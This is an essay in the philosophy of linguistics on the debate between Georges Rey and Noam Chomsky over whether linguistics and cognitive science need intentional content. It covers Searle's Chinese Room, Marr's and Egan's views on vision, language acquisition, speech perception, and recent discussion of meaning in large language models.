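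Rey does not think a machine would have to be conscious for its states to have content. John Searle and Galen Strawson hold that nothing can have content without some connection to consciousness, which Rey says "just seems dogmatic" (p. 130). Jacob describes evidence supporting Rey. A word flashed too briefly for people to notice can still help them recognise a second word with a related meaning. Searle could say that people might have noticed the first word if it had stayed on the screen longer. Jacob replies that Searle never makes clear what counts as potentially conscious.

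In Searle's Chinese Room argument, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produces answers that look like a fluent speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the person runs one and still does not understand Chinese. Rey thinks the argument shows only that a formalism does not fix its own interpretation (p. 133). He thinks this leaves open whether a machine with the right connections to the world could understand Chinese. He is surprised that Chomsky has endorsed Searle's argument, given Chomsky's interest in an internalist semantics.

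Chomsky compared the question whether machines can think to whether planes can fly. English speakers say that planes fly and speakers of some other languages do not, but they agree on what planes do. Rey thinks the question about machines is harder, because nobody knows what a machine and a person would need to have in common to both represent Vienna (p. 112). He compares it to the puzzle about the sentence "This representation is not true", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false, a puzzle nobody can solve just by deciding how to use the word "true" (p. 130).

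Chomsky replies that Vienna has no bearing on the matter (p. 280). He agrees with Alan Turing that the question of whether machines think is too meaningless to discuss. In his I-language, he says, planes fly, submarines don't swim, and "my brain and computer don't think". He does not mean that brains are better or worse than computers in this respect. People think, and he could start applying "think" to brains and computers too, as English speakers came to apply "fly" to planes.

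Rey and Chomsky are closer on this than they seem. Rey says that using mental words without presupposing intentionality would be "a mere terminological decision" (p. 113). If content is not a real property, he should accept that Chomsky is right about machines. Once engineers had described everything a machine computes and does, people could only decide whether to call it thinking. But if content is a real property, a machine either has states with content or lacks them, and changing how we use "think" would not alter that. Chomsky's remarks about planes and submarines are convincing only to someone who already doubts that content is real, so they give Rey no separate reason to change his mind.

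Philosophers now have much the same argument about language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Piantadosi and Hill applied a role theory of meaning to these models. The theory comes from Harman, whom Rey also cites for "and". If meaning consists largely in relations between concepts, a model might learn it from text alone. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) objects, much as Rey does with the war and the chess game, that learning which words tend to go together does not settle what any of them means. Other researchers have looked for matches between a model's internal states and the world. In some models, for example, the states that colour words produce resemble one another roughly as the colours do. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that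 such matches are easy to find and may be coincidental. He thinks a match could give a model content about colours if the model used it in a way that explained its success at some task. He argues that it takes experiments to find out whether text-only models do this.

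## Can linguistics do without intentional content?

Neither Rey nor Chomsky has a theory of content that the other accepts, but scientists often use notions they cannot yet define. Rey therefore asks in his chapter what Chomsky's theory would lose without any talk of representing things (p. 120). If it would lose nothing, Chomsky can ignore the puzzles about content. Their 2003 debate on this question was mainly about vision and how children acquire a grammar. Rey's later work adds a case based on how people hear speech.

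### Vision

Chomsky's model of a science without intentional content is David Marr's theory of vision, published in *Vision* (1982). Marr thought that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. At the top level, which he called "computational", the theorist describes what the device does, as a mapping from one kind of information to another, and why this mapping suits the task. At the middle level, she specifies the device's representations and its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that turns input into output. At the bottom level, she describes the hardware, which in an animal is nerve cells.

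One of Marr's mechanisms is a filter that works early in vision. It takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image, smooths out small irregularities and calculates how the intensity changes across the image. Sharp changes often come from the edges of things. The filter computes ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the array of intensities and G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped function for averaging each point with its neighbours. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how quickly the slope of the intensity changes, and ∗ (convolution) means applying the combined filter ∇²G at every point.

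The philosopher Frances Egan, in her chapter of *Chomsky and His Critics* (pp. 89–104), argues that this formula determines what kind of mechanism the filter is. If the ear contained a filter that computed the same function on sounds, a computational theorist would count it as the same mechanism. Egan sees the same idea in Chomsky's remark that another organism might have Peter's I-language and use it for moving about. In Marr's theory, the structures he calls edges normally appear when there is a change in depth, surface orientation, lighting or reflectance. In a strange enough environment, the same structures might respond to something else, or to nothing in particular.

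Chomsky agrees with all this, but Egan does not think it makes content useless. People want a theory of vision to explain how animals can see the distance and shape of things. A formula about intensities does not explain this ability until someone adds that certain structures represent depth or edges. Egan compares this to astronomy, where Copernicus and Kepler denied that planets move backwards but still had to explain why they appear to.

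Rey thinks Egan puts the formula at the wrong level (pp. 121–123). At the top level, Marr asked what the goal of the computation is, why it is appropriate and what the logic of its strategy is. Rey takes these to be questions about what the states represent. He puts the formula at "level-1.8", close to the algorithm, because it specifies the result the algorithm must reach but not what that result is for. Marr did write that, from a computational point of view, the formula specifies precisely what the retina does, which favours Egan. Rey suspects that Marr used "computational" in two ways without noticing (p. 134), and this seems the fairest reading of the passages.

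Rey also doubts that the comparison with vision helps Chomsky. Linguists have nothing like Marr's formula to replace their talk of nouns, verbs and agents, so nobody has shown what a grammar would look like without such talk. Chomsky could answer, as Adger does, that "noun" already names a kind of structure and needs no replacement.

In his reply to Egan, Chomsky discusses cases where people see something without a suitable object in front of them (p. 273). Experimenters can flash images that make people see an edge where no object has one. Two lights that flash in turn can look like one light moving. The same theory has to explain these cases and ordinary sight, so Chomsky thinks a notion of content that covers only ordinary sight would be of little interest. He prefers to say that the mind "constructs" what people see rather than "recovers" what is there.

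This is a good objection to anyone who equates content with whatever is in front of the viewer. It is weaker against Rey, who can say that the viewer represents an edge that isn't there. Egan can say that the visual system has made a mistake. In a passage she quotes, Chomsky had already objected that calling something a failure only reflects human purposes. She replies that the mistake may explain why an animal fails at something it must do to survive (p. 101).

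Egan has since moved closer to Chomsky. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarises her 2025 book, she says that a complete theory includes an "ecological component", a set of facts about which internal structures normally correlate with which things in the animal's surroundings. Together with the computation, these facts explain why the animal succeeds, without treating any structure as a representation. She calls content a "gloss", an informal description that theorists choose for their purposes. For example, one state of a frog correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. A theorist may say that it means any of these, depending on whether they are studying the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the mechanism itself.

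In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta quotes Egan as granting that Chomsky is in a sense right, because a naturalistic theory must eventually drop the notion of content. Egan adds that the intentional gloss is still needed to show that the theory has explained what people wanted explained.

Orlandi (2026), reviewing Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that even if theorists cannot decide whether the frog's state represents "fly" or "food", it does not follow that the state represents nothing, or that its content depends on their interests. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, also defends the explanatory role of content against Egan. A reader of Egan's summary objected that she relies on content when she speaks of a "prey-catching mechanism", because using that phrase already involves interpreting the frog's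 behaviour. Egan answered that theorists can describe an ability in terms of content and still explain it in other terms. This is a fair answer, because an explanation need not use the same terms as the question.

### How children acquire a grammar

Rey thinks learning may provide a better argument for content, because anyone who tests a hypothesis must have states that can be true or false. In 1965 Chomsky listed what a child needs to learn a language (quoted on p. 108). She needs ways to represent the signals she hears and their structure. She also needs an initial limit on the possible hypotheses about the language, a method for working out what each hypothesis implies about each sentence, and a method for selecting one that fits the evidence.

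In *Rules and Representations* (1980), Chomsky wrote that it is sometimes convenient to think of the child's mind as generating grammars and testing them against experience. He called this a metaphor and added, "I don't think it should be taken seriously" (quoted on p. 125). He suggested that perhaps some grammars are more accessible to the child than others, and she ends up with the most accessible one compatible with what she has heard.

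Rey treats this as a retraction with serious consequences. Antigens trigger immunity, but they are not evidence for it. If speech triggers a grammar in the same way, nothing in the child needs to be true or false. Her brain might then realise a grammar without representing it (p. 125). Rey sees signs of this in Chomsky's later theory, whose principles include "least effort" and "shortest move". These concern the shape of syntactic trees, not whether a hypothesis is likely to be true.

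Chomsky denies that he ever held the hypothesis-testing view (p. 279), so he says there was "nothing to retract". He says he used the word "hypothesis" informally in 1965 to outline a problem, and that the solutions he then suggested did not involve forming or confirming hypotheses. He compares his usage to that of Konrad Lorenz, who wrote of "innate working hypotheses" in animals without supposing that a duckling thinks whatever it sees first must be its mother.

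The 1980 passage supports Chomsky's account of his own history, because he says there that he had used the metaphor only occasionally. The 1965 list is harder to read as metaphor, since working out what each hypothesis implies about each sentence is quite a specific task. But even this list does not show that the child believes anything. A coin-sorting machine can try a coin against one slot after another until it fits, and nobody would say that it has confirmed a hypothesis about the coin.

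If Chomsky is right about what he meant, Rey loses some of his evidence that the theory is committed to intentional content. By Rey's own reasoning, talk of representation may then explain nothing in the theory of acquisition, a conclusion Chomsky has no reason to resist.

Rey doubts that triggering is a full explanation, however (p. 126). In English the main word of a phrase usually comes first, so "read" comes before "books", while in Japanese the verb comes last. A child who hears particular phrases with one order adopts that order for phrases in general. An antibody can fit an antigen's chemical shape, but "read books" and "eat apples" have no sound in common that could trigger the choice of order. The child apparently has to treat "read" and "eat" as the same kind of word first. That makes the comparison with immunity too simple, but it does not show that the child needs a state that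 is about verbs. The same problem arises whenever anyone understands speech.

### Hearing speech

Rey calls the items that grammars mention, such as phonemes, nouns and noun phrases, standard linguistic entities. In *Conventions, Intuitions and Linguistic Inexistents* (2006), he argues that their existence in space and time is very doubtful, and that hearing them is a stable illusion. He usually compares them to the Kanizsa figure. In its best-known form, three black discs, each with a wedge missing, make people see a white triangle lying on top of them. Nobody has drawn the triangle, and there isn't one in the viewer's brain. In his 2020 book, Rey says that standard linguistic entities are "intentional inexistents", things that people represent but that do not exist. He calls this view "folieism".

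Rey can cite Chomsky in support. In 1968 Chomsky and Morris Halle wrote that experiments gave no evidence that speech physically contains stress patterns in anything like the detail people hear. Syntax is even further from the sound. In "John seems to Bill to want to help himself", linguists posit an unpronounced subject before "help" and a branching structure that no sound wave has. Michael Devitt objected that communication would then depend on "miraculous guesses". Rey answered in an interview with Filosofisk supplement that people's minds are so well designed for this that a listener can usually construct the words a speaker intended from the sound waves alone.

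In *Why Language Exists*, McDonald defends the ordinary view that there are words and sentences. Utterances of "Aristotle" vary a great deal in sound, and the written name has nothing physical in common with the spoken one, but competent speakers recognise them all. McDonald points out that nobody can define tables by their physical properties either, and that this is no reason to deny that tables exist. This seems a good reason to keep saying that words exist, but it doesn't explain how listeners recognise things that share no physical feature. Rey's argument for content starts from that question.

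The guiding principle of Rey's 2020 book is that "intentionality is needed where mere transduction gives out". A transducer responds directly to a physical property, as a cell in the eye responds to light. Being a verb is not a property that could act on the ear, so Rey concludes that people must respond to representations of verbs. He adds that a person can say, hear and think of the same verb, so the systems for grammar, perception and thought need a "common coin" to exchange information, which he thinks is shared content.

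In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Collins agrees that these systems must be able to use one another's products, but he does not think shared content explains how they do it. Linguists studying the problem look for algorithms that map one kind of structure onto another. Syntax is hierarchical, for instance, but people have to pronounce words one after another. Richard Kayne proposed in 1994 that c-command fixes the order. In "Mary read the book", "Mary" c-commands "read" but "read" does not c-command "Mary", so "Mary" comes first. The algorithm needs no content that both systems share. Tanya Reinhart used another algorithm to work out from c-command what a pronoun can refer to. Chomsky's recent work includes one that labels a combination of words by searching for its main word.

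Collins also points out that some elements of syntax play no part in how people analyse the sentences they hear, so the two systems would share at best a "partial coin". He concludes that talk of common content describes the result of these mappings without explaining it, much like Egan's gloss.

These examples work well against Rey's claim about how syntax connects with pronunciation. They are less convincing about hearing, because Kayne's algorithm starts from a structure and a listener has to find one. In a note on page 132 of his 2003 chapter, Rey mentions the sound of "the skaters waltz", which could be a sentence about skaters or the name of a piece of music. A listener who chooses wrongly has made a mistake, and it is natural to say she tried the wrong hypothesis. Dupre, who doubts much of Rey's theory, agrees that hypothesis-testing models of speech perception seem to favour Rey.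 Collins could still say that the listener's brain only builds one structure instead of another, but he would need to explain what makes one of them a mistake.

Collins also objects more generally to Rey's method. Rey does not define intentionality and asks for patience, since a notion can be useful before anyone has defined it. Collins accepts that this was true of continuity in the early calculus, but replies that mathematicians introduced that notion for a specific purpose, while philosophers have argued about intentionality for many centuries. Some of their theories would not suit Rey, such as the view, which goes back to Alexius Meinong, that merely intentional objects exist in some way. That view would bring back the abstract linguistic objects that Katz believed in and Rey rejects. Collins therefore wants an account of intentionality specific to language, and he suspects that a notion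 of structure may replace "aboutness" there. He also raises the difficulty about unpronounced elements, which is a problem for Rey's theory of what fixes content too.

In *Chomsky and Intentionality* (2021), a chapter he wrote with Rey, Collins describes a model in which theorists use a representational format to keep track of the states of the language faculty, but the states themselves need not represent anything. This would explain why linguists talk as they do. In her 2025 book, Egan similarly compares content to a temperature scale. As Orlandi explains the comparison, saying that something is at 20°C does not imply that it contains a number. Orlandi replies that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe to someone. Linguists cannot freely choose which words to classify as nouns either, but this shows only that the classes are real,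 which Chomsky accepts.

### Rey's dilemma

Rey ends his 2003 chapter with a dilemma for Chomsky (pp. 127–128), which has three premises:

1. Either Chomsky's account of grammatical ability requires intentional content and CRTT, or it does not.
2. If it does, Chomsky must explain how he understands words like "representation", "cognize" and "information", and where his theory needs them and why.
3. If it does not, he must state the theory without them, and give a good reason to count grammar as part of the mind and not as a non-mental system that the mind happens to use.

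Rey concludes that Chomsky owes an explanation either way. The first premise is open to question, because it treats the account as a single whole. A theory of syntax might not need content even if a theory of how people hear sentences does. Rey allows for something like this in a note (p. 135), where he suggests confining Chomsky's rejection of content to the grammatical faculty.

On the first horn, Chomsky agrees that he must explain the terms he introduces, but says that these do not include intentional content and CRTT as Rey understands them (p. 287). This amounts to taking the second horn. Chomsky also believes he has already stated his theory without the disputed words, as when he restates "cognize".

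Rey also demands a reason to call grammar mental. Chomsky says he does not understand this demand, but on page 281 he gives something like a reason. He says it makes sense to call the language faculty a cognitive system because it helps determine what Jones knows, such as what an expression means. This reason is incomplete, because the lens of Jones's eye also helps determine what he knows, and nobody calls the lens cognitive. Chomsky could add that the language faculty, unlike the lens, computes. Rey would then ask why computing without content should be enough for a mind.

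No linguistic analysis of a particular sentence depends on whether linguistics needs intentional content. But Chomsky's claim to have revived the rationalist doctrine of innate knowledge may depend on it, since an innate structure that isn't about anything is not obviously knowledge.

Rey also offers Chomsky an agnostic alternative (p. 128). Linguists could describe grammar as mathematicians describe arithmetic, as an abstract domain, and leave open how the brain is sensitive to it. Rey thinks this was almost Chomsky's position in 1965, when he wrote that a generative grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". Chomsky does not take up the offer in his reply. It would not suit him, because he thinks the brain has the structure the grammar describes, and someone who describes arithmetic makes no such claim about a calculator.

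### Was Chomsky an instrumentalist about content?

Jutronić (2005), in *Chomsky amongst the Philosophers*, suggests that Chomsky's answers to Rey are more coherent if Chomsky is an instrumentalist about content, treating talk of content as a useful tool without supposing that it describes anything real. Jutronić thinks that if Chomsky holds this position and it is tenable, he was justified in accusing Rey of misreading him. Rey could not then find an incoherence in linguistics by examining what philosophers or ordinary speakers mean by "knowledge" or "content".

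The proposal explains how Chomsky can be a realist about rules and categories while using "represent" and "information" only to introduce problems. It also explains his impatience with requests for definitions, since using such words as a convenience doesn't require a theory of content. The 1993 passage about keys, tables and computers had startled Rey, who suspected instrumentalism in it.

But Chomsky gives content a smaller role than instrumentalists usually do. They generally value a way of speaking because it helps them predict or organise what they observe, while Chomsky says that content plays no part in his theory. Egan accordingly classes him as an eliminativist, someone who thinks content has no place in science. His remarks about people in general do not fit either label neatly. In 1996 he was "reasonably confident" that mentalistic talk would have no place in explaining the world,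 but in 2000 he wrote that it was unknown whether a theory of people should involve intentional notions (both quoted on p. 127).

Jutronić's reading therefore fits Chomsky's remarks about linguistics better than his remarks about people. It also needs an explanation of why talk of content is useful if it describes nothing real. Egan's gloss would provide one, since it connects a theory of mechanisms with the abilities people wanted to understand. In 2003, however, Chomsky told her that the notion of representational content was too unclear for him even to have an opinion about its role (p. 272).
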